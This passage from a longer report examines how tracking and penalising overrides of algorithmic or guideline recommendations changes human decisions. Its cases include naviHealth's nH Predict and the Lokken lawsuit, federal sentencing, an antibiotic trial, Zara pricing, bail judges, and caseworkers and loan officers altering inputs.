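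Chance would matter very little for the whole company, which has many more patients, so it is important whether managers applied the target to the company or to individuals. A spokesperson told STAT that the target was based on company-wide data. Former case managers said supervisors held them to it personally, and the 2023 document listed it among an individual employee's goals.

Even if nH Predict's forecasts were perfectly accurate on average, the target would be unfair to some case managers. A case manager whose patients are sicker than the software can detect would exceed the target by doing the job properly, just as team B in the earlier example overrode more often because it had more wrong recommendations to correct. The company could not point to any peer-reviewed study of how accurately nH Predict forecasts discharge dates.

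### What former employees describe

The targets appear in the documents, but most of the evidence on how managers enforced them comes from former employees. Five spoke to STAT for its July 2023 article and three for its November one, nearly all anonymously because they feared professional or legal consequences. They said the atmosphere changed after UnitedHealth took over. Managers resisted attempts to extend care past the predicted date, and asked whether employees who kept trying needed retraining. The three interviewed in November said missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days.

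Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, is the only former case manager the articles name. She said her supervisor told her she had to stay under 3%, and later under 1%. The company put her on a performance plan and fired her in 2023 for failing to meet her goals. Those goals included the length-of-stay target, but she had also missed deadlines for filing documents, which she attributed to her caseload. Her dismissal therefore does not show that missing the target was enough by itself to get someone fired.

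Supervisors also compared case managers by how many of their patients appealed against a decision to stop payment. Lynch recalled being told that too many of hers did. An appeal typically added several days to a stay, which raised the company's costs and also counted against the case manager. The appeal and the longer stay each gave case managers a reason not to encourage an appeal, even when they privately agreed with the patient.

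In internal messages from 2021, some employees complained that medical directors had cut off patients whom staff had clearly marked as not ready to leave, including two who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". The company said it was unaware of these complaints and that it trained its physicians to read every document in a case. The messages predate the earliest target that STAT found, so pressure to keep to the predicted dates did not begin with the 3% figure.

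Former employees did not generally blame the software. Several found its picture of a patient's condition useful, and one supported using it because most people want to go home and are less likely to catch an infection there. Some extensions that case managers wanted were not justified. Lynch described a man recovering from knee surgery who could not yet climb the stairs in his home when his predicted discharge date arrived. Her manager told her to ask whether the nursing home had taught him to go up and down them on his bottom. Lynch felt terrible asking, and the nursing home's director of rehabilitation replied that he was not yet safe on the stairs. But Lynch also said that Medicare's rules did not seem to support a longer stay.

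Nursing homes have had their own financial reasons to keep patients too long, so some stays that ran past the prediction may have been wasteful. Without an independent review of the cases, nobody can say how many of the extensions that the target discouraged were needed to correct a wrong prediction.

### What the company disputes

UnitedHealth does not deny that the 1% target existed. A naviHealth spokesperson told STAT that it was one of several performance measures, and that the company would not apply it to an individual patient's care or judge an employee by it alone. If case managers missed it, supervisors would look more closely at the reasons. UnitedHealth denied that naviHealth "uses or incentivizes employees to use a tool to deny care", and said that medical directors decide on denials using Medicare's criteria.

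The company went further in its February 2026 court filing, stating that medical directors make these decisions without relying on nH Predict, and that the software helps care coordinators plan for a patient's discharge and schedule reviews. It argued that coordinators' performance measures are irrelevant to the lawsuit because coordinators cannot deny coverage.

That argument leaves out what coordinators can do. A medical director can end a patient's coverage only after someone sends the case for review, and a coordinator who is sure the patient still qualifies can approve more days herself. If a target makes her less willing to approve them, more cases will reach the physicians, and she may argue less strongly for the patient in the file the physician reads. The software would then affect who keeps their coverage even if no physician looked at its estimate.

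At least one physician did look at the software's estimate. Records that STAT obtained from a 2019 case show that a naviHealth medical director cited the estimate of 16.6 days when asserting that an 85-year-old woman with a shattered shoulder no longer qualified for coverage. A judge later found the decision to stop paying "at best, speculative". Her plan was with a different insurer, and UnitedHealth did not yet own naviHealth, so the case does not prove that UnitedHealth's physicians work the same way.

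A current and a former employee told STAT that staff had also used the nH Predict algorithm to screen requests for admission to nursing homes, until the company stopped this in the summer of 2023. naviHealth declined to discuss this at the time, saying only that it did not use the tool for coverage decisions. The company's filing says that coordinators have not used nH Predict "for any aspect" of those reviews since May 2023, which implies that they did before and so supports STAT's report.

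The agency that runs Medicare has since made its rules stricter. It told insurers that from 2024 they could not end this kind of care based on an algorithm's prediction alone, and that a qualified clinician must first reassess the patient. The rule covers how insurers make coverage decisions, but it does not obviously forbid them to judge staff by how closely patients' stays match a prediction.

### The Lokken lawsuit

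The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, and other patients have since joined them. The case is named after Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, a post on HEALTH CARE un-covered, a blog critical of insurers, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs allege that the company used nH Predict in place of physicians to deny coverage, and they want to represent everyone affected.

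Reports about the lawsuit often say the software has a "90% error rate". As HEALTH CARE un-covered explains, this figure comes from the complaint and is based on the share of appealed denials that were overturned. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If both figures are right, about 0.18% of denials were overturned on appeal, 0.02% were upheld, and the rest were never tested. This is another instance of selective labels. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 90% figure cannot be applied to all denials.

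In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let the plaintiffs continue with claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The remaining question is whether the company followed its insurance documents, which said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions.

UnitedHealth then opposed handing over records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined naviHealth employees, citing a 2021 case in the same court. The plaintiff in that case had argued that bad performance reviews drove employees to act improperly to improve their figures, and the court called this reasoning "too remote and speculative" to justify opening personnel files.

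The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on 9 March, refused the plaintiffs' request for every naviHealth employee's disciplinary records. But it found the documents about care coordinators "directly relevant", and ordered UnitedHealth to produce evaluation, pay and discipline records for all coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this kind of care. The records must go back to November 2017. The order leaves open whether the company used nH Predict to decide coverage.

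These records could fill the main gap in the evidence about naviHealth. UnitedHealth's plans began using the software in July 2019, so the documents should show whether the company changed its goals for staff then, after the 2020 takeover, or only later. They could also show how many employees faced discipline solely for missing a length-of-stay target. It is uncertain how much of this the public will see.

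The order also cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using the company naviHealth and its software, nH Predict. UnitedHealthcare began using both at the same time, so the increase does not isolate the effect of the software. It is even weaker evidence about the effect of the targets, the earliest of which dates from 2022.

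The court later gave UnitedHealth until 29 April 2026 to hand over the documents, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs*. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

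In August 2026 the two sides were still arguing about which defences UnitedHealth may use. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) opposes a late attempt to add one based on the "filed rate doctrine", which can protect prices filed with a regulator from challenge in court. This defence matters because the plaintiffs want compensation for premiums they say were too high for the service they received. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that bought naviHealth, has said that the lawsuit "has no merit", according to Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

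### Comparing the two workplaces

| | Allegheny hotline | naviHealth case managers |
|---|---|---|
| What managers track | How often staff override the mandatory high-risk flag | Total days in nursing homes, compared with the software's predictions |
| Who sees the figure | The county's analysts, and staff who attend the monthly meetings | Supervisors, and employees who saw the 2023 presentation |
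| Stated limit | None confirmed, though some staff believed in one | 3% in 2022 and 1% in 2023 |
| What follows from exceeding it | Staff feared an accusation of not using the tool | A closer look by supervisors, according to the company; possible discipline or dismissal, according to former employees |
| Main evidence | Interviews with 13 staff and observation of most of them at work | Internal documents and interviews with former employees |

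Staff at both workplaces described going along with an algorithm they thought was wrong. In Allegheny they did so without a confirmed limit on overrides or any documented punishment for them, so expecting criticism may be enough to make workers comply. The interviews don't show which workplace put more pressure on staff. The former naviHealth employees who agreed to talk to journalists may also have been unhappier than those who did not, whereas Kawakami and colleagues spoke to people still doing the job.

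Adherence affected the two employers' finances differently. According to STAT, a 2022 paper co-written by the executive in charge of naviHealth reported average savings of more than 20% per episode of care, so keeping patients to short predicted stays was part of what the company sold to insurers. In Allegheny, following the tool more often would cost the county money. One screener guessed that the county would need at least 50% more caseworkers if the hotline always followed the tool's recommendations. Some county staff still felt pressure to agree with the tool, although the county's analysts had no obvious financial reason to discourage overrides and may simply have thought it was better at recognising children at risk.

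## Measured effects of reports, required reasons and peer comparison

Hotline staff in Allegheny and former naviHealth employees described pressure to agree with an algorithm, but their accounts cannot show how much that pressure changed their decisions. Studies of judges, doctors and retail managers have measured such changes. In several of them, the recommendation came from a written guideline rather than a *learned model*, software that makes predictions from patterns in past cases. The difference matters more for the quality of decisions than for adherence, because a guideline may be right for nearly every case it covers, whereas even a good learned model is wrong often enough that staff sometimes need to override it.

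### Closer scrutiny of lenient judges

Federal judges in the United States sentence offenders under guidelines that the Sentencing Commission writes. The judge determines the seriousness of the offence and the offender's criminal record, and the guidelines give a range of months for that combination. Until January 2005 the range was binding, though judges could depart from it for certain reasons. Each departure overrode a fixed rule, and nearly all resulted in a sentence below the range.

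By 2003 Congress had concluded that judges were departing too often from the sentencing guidelines. It had seen figures, reported in *The Arc of the Pendulum* (Stith, 2008), showing that the share of cases with a downward departure more than doubled from 8.5% in 1995 to over 18% in 2001. These figures exclude departures that rewarded offenders for helping prosecutors.

Part of that increase came from a change in the mix of cases. Courts in border districts were handling more immigration cases, and prosecutors there asked for shorter sentences to speed them up. The Commission later estimated that prosecutors had agreed to about 40% of the 2001 departures, so judges had departed without the government's support in only about 11% of cases. *Have Federal Judges Changed Their Sentencing Practices?* (Schanzenbach, 2005) used all federal sentences between 1993 and 2001 to argue that sentencing had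 not changed appreciably. Stith points out that the result depends on the starting year. With adjustments for district and type of case, and without plea bargains, Schanzenbach's method gives a departure rate of about 13% in 1996 and 15% in 2001, but only 9% in 1995.

Congress responded with the Feeney Amendment, which became law on 30 April 2003 as part of a larger act on child exploitation. It restricted judges' power to sentence outside the guidelines and required appeal courts to review downward departures. In a *Prepared Statement* (2006) to a congressional committee, Hinojosa, the chair of the U.S. Sentencing Commission, said that judges who went outside the range had to state specific reasons in the written judgment. Each district's chief judge also had to ensure that the Commission received a report of every sentence within 30 days, according to the Commission's *Sourcebooks of Federal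 Sentencing Statistics* page.

Federal judges have life tenure, so nobody could dismiss them or cut their pay for departing from the guidelines. But an appeal court could reverse them, and politicians could attack them. Stith reports that after a Minnesota judge told Congress in 2002 that guideline sentences were too severe, the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee threatened to investigate all of the judge's sentences.

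The table uses the rates in Hinojosa's statement. The last column is 100% minus the other two, and is the closest thing to an override rate for judges.

| Period | Within the guideline range | Below the range with the government's support | Outside the range without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to September 2001 | 64.0% | 24.4% | 11.6% |
| Year to September 2002 | 65.0% | 23.9% | 11.1% |
| October 2002 to April 2003, before the Amendment | 68.3% | 22.3% | 9.4% |
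| May 2003 to June 2004, after the Amendment | 71.7% | 22.0% | 6.3% |
| January 2005 to January 2006, with advisory guidelines | 62.2% | 23.7% | 14.1% |

The rate of judges' own departures fell by a third after the Amendment, from 9.4% to 6.3%. The share of lenient sentences supported by prosecutors hardly changed, so it did not offset this fall. In migrant-smuggling cases the rate of judges' own departures nearly halved, from 13.6% to 7.2%, while in theft and fraud cases it fell only from 6.6% to 6.0%. The Amendment also wrote the prosecutors' fast-track programme for immigration cases into law, so some of the leniency that courts had previously recorded as the judge's decision may afterwards have been recorded as the prosecutor's request.

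Freeborn and Hartmann (2009), in *Judicial Discretion and Sentencing Behavior*, estimated the Amendment's effect using all federal sentences between 1999 and 2004, controlling for the type of offence, the district, and the offender's criminal history and demographics. By their estimate, the Amendment reduced the probability of a downward departure by 5% and lengthened prison sentences by two months. They found no evidence that judges had adjusted sentences to get round it.

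The 5% fall is probably five percentage points, because Stith's raw figures show departures for reasons other than cooperation falling from about 18% of cases in 2001 to about 13% in 2003 and 2004. A relative fall of 5% would be less than one point.

Some of the fall might have happened without the Amendment. Judges' own departures were already becoming rarer, and if they had kept falling at the same pace as between fiscal year 2002 and the months before the Amendment, that would account for nearly 2 of the 3.1 points. The earlier decline may also have been a reaction to scrutiny, because the threats against the Minnesota judge began in 2002. But this trend is uncertain because the figures for 2001 and 2002 rely on the Commission's estimates of which departures prosecutors had supported.

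The Amendment made departures more visible, but it also required the U.S. Sentencing Commission to review the permitted grounds for downward departures and amend the guidelines, according to the Commission. A judge who stopped departing may have feared the report or the appeal court, or may no longer have had legal grounds to depart. The law applied to all federal judges at once, so there is no unaffected group for comparison.

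The Commission had already been publishing departure rates for more than a decade before the Amendment, but a departure rarely had consequences. In 2000, judges made nearly 10,000 downward departures unrelated to cooperation, and the government appealed 13 of them. So the Amendment is evidence about what happens when an existing count begins to have consequences.

Fewer departures alone cannot easily explain the extra two months in prison. Five fewer departures per 100 cases would raise the average by two months only if each departure that judges gave up added 40 months to a sentence, and the average sentence was 56 months. Judges may also have made their remaining departures smaller. Other factors strongly affected sentence length too. After the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005, judges' own departures more than doubled, yet the average sentence rose from 57 to 58 months.

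It is also unclear whether longer sentences are better, because there is no correct sentence to compare them with. The guidelines did have a measurable aim, which was that similar offenders should get similar sentences whichever judge they faced. Fischman and Schanzenbach (2011), in *Do Standards of Review Matter?*, found that judges appointed by Democratic presidents were more lenient than those appointed by Republicans, and that the gap widened significantly when appeal courts deferred to the trial judge. Strict review therefore made judges more consistent, but if a guideline is too harsh for some kind of offender, strict review also leads judges to sentence those offenders too harshly.

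Judges who had taken office before the guidelines existed departed from them more often and gave shorter sentences than their colleagues, and the standard of review had no significant effect on that difference. Fischman and Schanzenbach suggest that review constrains judges more when they respect the underlying rules. If employees behave similarly, a report on overrides will mainly change the decisions of those who already accept the software, and the software's firmest opponents will continue as before.

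Sentencing resembles a workplace where the recommendation has official backing and overrides go on record. But judges could read the guidelines and see which fact had produced the range, so they could explain why the rule did not suit the case. Allegheny's screeners cannot do that because they know little about how the software arrives at a score.

### A written reason in the patient's record

Antibiotics do not help with a common cold, and medical guidelines advise doctors not to prescribe them for it. Doctors often do so anyway, which makes each such prescription an override of a guideline. In a trial that Meeker and colleagues published in 2016, researchers tried to reduce these prescriptions at 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles, with 248 clinicians. EBSCO's *Behavioral Interventions Help Reduce Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescriptions for Acute Respiratory Infections*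 describes the three methods they tested:

- Accountable justification, in which a doctor who prescribed an antibiotic had to type a reason into the patient's electronic record.
- Peer comparison, in which doctors received emails comparing their rate of inappropriate prescriptions with that of the "top performers", the doctors with the lowest rates.
- Suggested alternatives, in which the software warned against antibiotics and offered other treatments.

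The researchers randomly assigned each practice to use none, one, two or all three of these interventions for 18 months. This let them compare all the practices that required a reason with all those that did not, regardless of which other interventions each practice used.

*How effective are social norms interventions in changing the clinical behaviours*, a review of such trials, describes the version of the required reason used in a pilot study. The screen showed a summary of the guideline, a request for the reason, and a notice that other clinicians could read the reason in the patient's record. If the doctor gave no reason, the record would state "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". A doctor who cancelled the prescription did not have to write anything.

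A doctor could therefore have followed the guideline to save time or to avoid looking careless to colleagues, and the trial's results can't distinguish the two motives. Allegheny's written justifications also take effort. The doctors were told who could read their justifications, but supervisors in Allegheny doubted that anybody read the ones written there.

Prescribing fell in every group, according to MDedge's *Behavioral interventions cut inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*. The table shows the share of visits at which doctors prescribed an antibiotic for a diagnosis that did not call for one.

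| Group | Before | By the end | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | 11.0 |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 18.1 |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 16.3 |

(The last column differs slightly from the other two because of rounding.)

Judging by the control group, more than half of the fall in each of the other groups would have happened anyway. Requiring a reason accounts for about 7 percentage points of the fall, and peer comparison for about 5. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, another review, gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 9.1 points for the effect of requiring a reason. These effects are still large. If the doctors who had to give reasons had improved only as much as the control group, their rate of inappropriate prescribing would have ended at about 12%, so the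 requirement prevented more than half of the inappropriate prescriptions that would have remained without it.

The pilot study, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (Persell and colleagues, 2016), shows how misleading the same figures could be without a control group. It tested the same three methods on a smaller scale, with about 3,100 visits in the intervention year. Prescribing for diagnoses that did not call for antibiotics fell from 24.7% to 5.2%, nearly the same fall as the full trial found among doctors who had to give reasons. But the pilot's figure was the average for all participants, and none of the three methods had a significant effect on it.

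All the participants had taken a short course on the guidelines beforehand, and they probably knew that researchers were watching their prescriptions. Either could have changed how they prescribed. The pilot was also too small to rule out a useful effect. The confidence interval for the intervention's effect ranged from more than halving the odds of an inappropriate prescription to more than doubling them.

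An employer that starts tracking overrides usually has only the figures from before and after the change. If it also trains staff, updates the software or announces that it cares about overrides, it will tend to credit the tracking with all of the difference.

In this trial, better adherence was nearly equivalent to better decisions because the researchers counted only diagnoses for which antibiotics were inappropriate. They also checked for harm by counting patients who came back within 30 days with a possible bacterial infection. 2 Minute Medicine's *Behavioral interventions reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescription* reports a modest increase in return visits at practices that used both a required reason and peer comparison. A few of the antibiotics that doctors withheld may therefore have been useful, although a return visit doesn't prove that an antibiotic would have prevented it.

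2 Minute Medicine also notes that each combination had only about four to seven practices, and that 70% of the doctors approached agreed to take part. Employees whose managers track their overrides usually cannot decline. Doctors who disliked the idea may have stayed out of the trial, so a compulsory scheme might meet more resistance than this one did.

### After the prompts and emails stopped

CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports that inappropriate prescribing had risen at the same practices a year after the trial ended. Only the doctors who had received peer comparisons, and not those who had been required to give reasons, were still doing significantly better than the control group.

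A plausible explanation is that having to give a reason made antibiotics more trouble to prescribe, but only while the requests continued. Doctors could remember from the emails that some colleagues hardly ever prescribed antibiotics for these complaints, which may have changed what they considered normal.

If that is right, an organisation that requires a reason for overrides will have to keep requiring it for as long as it wants the effect. Peer comparison could keep influencing staff after the emails stop, which is useful only if they learn the right thing from it. The best rate of antibiotic prescribing for a cold is close to zero, so the doctor with the lowest rate is a good example. But the best override rate for a learned model depends on how often the model is wrong, which managers often don't know. If they present the person who overrides least as the top performer, staff may learn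 to override too little and keep doing so after the ranking ends.

Who sees the comparison also matters. The emails in the antibiotic trial went to the doctors themselves and were meant to change their habits. When supervisors or an entire team see the ranking, as they did with some of naviHealth's monthly results, a low rank can harm the worker even if she learns nothing from it. The trial is evidence for private comparison, but it does not estimate the added effect of showing the results to others.

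### A benchmark on the screen at Zara

Adherence can also rise when nobody reports overrides to a superior. Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, uses software to recommend markdowns during clearance sales, but its managers can set different prices. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca used data from seven clearance campaigns to study when managers depart from these recommendations and by how much.

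Adherence was low at first, so Zara changed what the software displayed. Showing managers a measure of revenue had no significant effect on their adherence. Adding a reference point for that measure, so that managers could tell whether a figure was good or bad, increased adherence. It also made managers less likely to mark a product down when the software recommended keeping its price unchanged.

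The response differed between managers. According to a research brief in UCLA Anderson Review, adherence rose only slightly among those responsible for countries where Zara owned its shops, who had begun to take the measure into account before it appeared on their screens. Managers were also more likely to follow a recommendation that matched the rule of thumb they had used before the software arrived. Some of the decisions recorded as adherence would have been the same without the software, as with the caseworkers in Douglas County.

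The brief quotes the researchers' conclusion that higher adherence came from "small changes on the information presented to managers", with no structural change to the optimisation behind the prices. For override monitoring, the study is mainly useful as a warning against crediting monitoring with an increase that something else may have caused. If a company introduces a dashboard that explains the software's advice to staff and starts sending their override rates to head office in the same month, the explanation alone could account for any rise in adherence.

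Zara's software calculates its recommendations from data, so this case is closer to that of a learned model than the sentencing and antibiotics cases are. Higher adherence is good for Zara only if the software's prices earn more than the ones managers would have chosen. The managers' reluctance to leave prices unchanged suggests a systematic habit that a benchmark could correct, but they also had information about their markets that the software lacked.

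### Bail judges before an election

In some parts of the United States, judges who set bail have to win elections to keep their jobs. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) uses competitive elections between party candidates to study whether public scrutiny leads judges to make better use of a predictive algorithm.

Just before the general election, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow the algorithm's recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. In their online appendix, Angelova and colleagues track judges from a year before the election to a year after it. They use *difference-in-differences*, which subtracts the change among judges not affected by an election from the change among those who are, so that a trend common to both groups does not count as an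 effect of the election.

The temporary rise in adherence did little to improve decisions, as rates of pretrial misconduct barely changed. One might expect fewer overrides to help, because most judges in the same economists' earlier bail study did worse than the software when they overrode it.

The kind of override that judges gave up may explain the difference. In the earlier study by Angelova and colleagues, the software did better by choosing different people to release, not by releasing fewer. Before an election, judges followed more of the recommendations to detain, which makes them stricter without making them better at identifying dangerous defendants. Jailing more people should prevent some misconduct simply because they are in custody, so the small change in misconduct suggests that there were few extra detentions or that most of those defendants would not have committed misconduct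 if released.

This pattern fits the lopsided blame discussed earlier, because an approaching election makes it riskier to wrongly release a defendant but not to wrongly detain one.

Angelova and colleagues conclude that this kind of scrutiny will not make the use of algorithms in bail more effective. Their conclusion may not apply to employers. An election raises both the public's attention and the judge's stake in public opinion, and the study cannot show which of them changed the decisions. Voters also assess judges on the cases that reach the news, not on a monthly table of overrides. A manager who examined both kinds of mistake could create quite different incentives.

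### The studies side by side

| Study | Source of the recommendation | What changed | Adherence | Quality of decisions | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal sentencing, 1999–2004 (Freeborn and Hartmann) | Written guidelines, legally binding at the time | Specific reasons, reports to the Commission, stricter appeals, and fewer permitted grounds | Rose; downward departures fell by an estimated 5% | No agreed measure; sentences two months longer | Judges' departures stayed low for the 14 months to June 2004 |
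| Federal sentencing under strict and deferential review (Fischman and Schanzenbach) | The same guidelines | How readily appeal courts overturned sentences | Strict review constrained most judges, but did not narrow the gap between older and newer appointees | Less difference between judges of different parties | Not a temporary measure |
| Antibiotic trial, required reason | Medical guideline | Reason visible to other clinicians in the patient's record | About 7 points fewer inappropriate prescriptions than expected | Better, with slightly more return visits when combined with peer comparison | No longer better than the control group after a year |
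| Antibiotic trial, peer comparison | Medical guideline | Emails comparing doctors with top performers | About 5 points fewer | As above | Still better than the control group after a year |
| Antibiotic pilot (Persell and colleagues) | Medical guideline | The same methods on a smaller scale | Improved overall, but no method had a significant effect | As in the full trial, adherence was close to quality | One year of intervention |
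| Zara (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca) | Pricing software | A revenue measure on the screen, then a reference point for it | Rose only with the reference point | Depends on whether the software prices better than managers | Data from seven clearance campaigns |
| Bail judges (Angelova and colleagues) | Predictive algorithm | An approaching election | Rose sharply for recommendations to detain | Little change in misconduct | Ended shortly after the election |

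Adherence rose in nearly every row of the table, which seems to contradict the Upwork experiment, where workers relied less on the AI when an evaluator could see it. The most likely reason is that most of these judges and doctors knew what they were expected to do. Congress had told judges that they departed too often, and the emails to doctors described those who prescribed least as the top performers. Workers on Upwork had to guess what the evaluator would think of heavy reliance on the AI.

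This supports the idea that the direction of the effect depends on what the observer appears to reward, though the studies are very different and the professions differ in other ways. A doctor who declines to give antibiotics for a cold looks competent because she is exercising medical judgment, whereas a freelancer who accepts an AI's answer may seem to lack judgment of her own. Tracking overrides of a learned model could have either effect, depending on what staff think their employer wants and whether agreeing with the model looks like skill.

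### From a guideline to a learned model

The antibiotic trial, which improved treatment for colds, has the best design of these studies, but its benefits are the hardest to transfer to other settings because nearly all the overrides it discouraged were mistaken. Team B from the earlier example makes 124 overrides per 1,000 recommendations, of which 90 are corrective. If requiring a reason cut both its corrective and its mistaken overrides by about 57%, the overall reduction in the trial, its wrong decisions would rise from 94 to about 126 per 1,000.

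A required reason might do better than that, because it could discourage some overrides more than others. A worker with a good reason can write it down in a sentence, but one with only a vague feeling may give up. In that case the rule would remove more mistaken overrides than corrective ones. It could also have the opposite effect, because an experienced screener may be right about a family without being able to say exactly why, while a careless one can enter a stock phrase such as "clinical judgment".

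The trial could not settle this because, by design, it contained so few overrides worth keeping. Its designers left out patients with other conditions that might justify an antibiotic, and in the pilot the software did not show the alert for patients whose chronic illnesses exempted them from the guideline. Doctors were therefore free to depart from the usual advice for the patients for whom it was most likely to be wrong.

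An organisation that uses a learned model can only partly copy this. It can exempt cases where it already knows the model is unreliable, such as records with missing data. But most of the model's errors will be in cases nobody has identified in advance, and a staff member who notices one still has to write the reason, send the report and accept a higher place in the ranking.

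## Agreeing on paper: changed inputs and compliance for show

A worker who disagrees with an algorithm can sometimes change its recommendation instead of overriding it. Many tools depend partly on information the worker enters. If she changes an answer and runs the software again, it may recommend what she had already decided to do. The record then shows agreement, so she avoids writing a reason, seeking a supervisor's approval and moving up the ranking.

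In the earlier calculation, a worker who faced a fixed penalty *k* for overriding did so only when *q*, the chance that the recommendation was wrong, was above (1 + *k*)/2. If she can also get her way by changing an input, she faces a different burden, *h*, which combines the trouble, the risk of discovery and her discomfort at entering something untrue. She will then depart from the recommendation whenever *q* is above the lower of (1 + *k*)/2 and (1 + *h*)/2.

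If *h* is 0.1, raising *k* from 0 to 0.1 moves her threshold from 0.50 to 0.55. Raising *k* further has no effect on her decisions, because she now changes inputs instead of overriding. Her override rate falls to zero, and a manager who sees only that figure will think the penalty has worked.

In practice, *h* varies with both the tool and the worker. A score based on court records leaves a worker little to alter, while a questionnaire about a child's behaviour leaves a lot. Scrupulous workers also find it harder to enter something false, so the workers with the highest override rates may be the ones who refuse to falsify a record.

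### Raising children's scores in Wisconsin

*A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) describes staff changing inputs at an agency that looks after about 1,300 children under contract to a Midwestern state. For the study, a researcher observed 55 meetings and interviewed 20 staff between August 2019 and March 2020. A later study of the same child-welfare system, *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023), identifies the state as Wisconsin.

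Caseworkers there must complete an assessment called Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths when a child enters care or moves to a new home, and again every six months. It has 104 items and covers the child's behaviour over the past 30 days. Its designers meant it to help people share information about what a child needs. The state now also uses the scores to calculate foster parents' payments, which are higher for children with greater needs.

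When foster parents think the payment is too low, caseworkers raise the child's scores until the software produces a higher one. Of the 20 interviewees, 18 recognised this practice. Caseworkers could instead leave the scores alone and request an "exceptional rate" to cover costs such as transport or school activities. But that takes extra time and needs a supervisor's approval, and staff found it easier to change the scores. One supervisor said people were unlikely to think of the exceptional rate until they were submitting an assessment due the next day. According to two data specialists, caseworkers' annual appraisals depended partly on submitting assessments on time.

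The exceptional rate is equivalent to an override here, and caseworkers can get the same result without one by changing the scores. New caseworkers learned from experienced colleagues how to do this "without raising any red flags", as Saxena and Guha put it.

Staff mostly did this to keep children in stable homes. The basic payment was low, so a family that could no longer afford to continue might give notice. The child would then have to move again, and good foster homes were scarce. But some foster parents treated the amount they had received for a previous child as their standard rate and pressed caseworkers to match it. Eight of the 20 interviewees saw nothing unethical in the resulting decisions.

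The scores also determine which services a child receives, so exaggerating them sent some children to therapy they did not need. One case manager described a therapist asking a child why he is so sad and the child answering that he isn't.

The interviews do not show how many assessments staff altered. Only two interviewees were case managers, and most of the others were supervisors or consultants, so much of the evidence is about what colleagues did. The study also does not report how many requests there were for exceptional rates. Its evidence concerns the effect of an approval step, which is only one part of override monitoring.

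Staff did not change the inputs of every tool they disliked. The same agency had to use a checklist for the risk of sex trafficking, and staff had to refer any child with three "at-risk" indicators, or one more serious indicator, to a specialist team. Fifteen interviewees said the checklist missed important context. Yet staff made referrals that seemed wrong to them, and the specialist team received more cases than it could handle. Staff probably treated this tool differently because no foster family's income depended on it.

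### Loan officers and the cut-off

Researchers can use bank records to measure how often employees change inputs and what happens afterwards. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) examined 242,011 consumer loan applications at a large European bank between May 2008 and June 2010. Software rated each applicant from 1 (best) to 24 (worst) and automatically rejected anyone rated worse than a cut-off. The bank's 5,634 loan officers could not override a rejection, so the override rate was zero by design, but they could change the applicant's details and ask for a new rating.

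The bank's official systems kept only the last attempt, but a little-used risk-management system stored all 442,255 attempts, which loan officers generally did not know. In May 2009, one loan officer entered a customer with debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900, and the software rejected the application by one notch. The application passed after the officer changed the income to €1,950 and the debts to €10,000. The officer then corrected the debts to €19,000, got another rejection, changed them back to €10,000 and made the loan. The official record shows a customer with debts of €10,000 who met the bank's standard.

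Loan officers received a fee for each loan, and these fees could add up to 25% to their salaries. They lost nothing if the customer defaulted. The bank also ranked them at least once a week. In January 2009 it tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 without lowering their sales targets. Applicants with a first rating of 12, who would previously have passed, now failed, and the average number of attempts for them rose by 0.83. The average hardly changed for applicants with a first rating of 11 or better, who passed under either rule.

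Allegheny County used secrecy to guard against manipulated inputs. That would have worked less well at this bank, because a loan officer could learn what the software responded to by trying different figures.

### When a changed input is a correction

A loan officer who re-enters an applicant's details may be correcting a mistake, as the bank would want. When the first attempt failed, the final rating was on average 0.61 notches better than the first, compared with 0.02 notches when the first attempt passed. Honest corrections could also produce a gap, because errors that make an applicant look worse make the first attempt more likely to fail, and loan officers have more reason to look for errors after a rejection.

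Berg and colleagues used later defaults to distinguish the two explanations. If extra attempts only corrected errors, loans with the same final rating should default equally often however many attempts they took. The table shows the 12-month default rate among borrowers whose final rating was exactly at the cut-off.

| Period | One or two attempts | More than two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Until December 2008 (cut-off of 14) | 7.09% | 12.15% |
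| From January 2009 (cut-off of 11) | 7.83% | 10.11% |

At other ratings, the number of attempts made no significant difference. Defaults were also more common when loan officers made changes quickly, and when the changes reduced a customer's recorded debts or costs. Debts and costs are easier to falsify than income, because an officer can leave out a debt but needs a document to support a higher salary. The first rating also predicted defaults, and the change between the first and last ratings did not improve the prediction.

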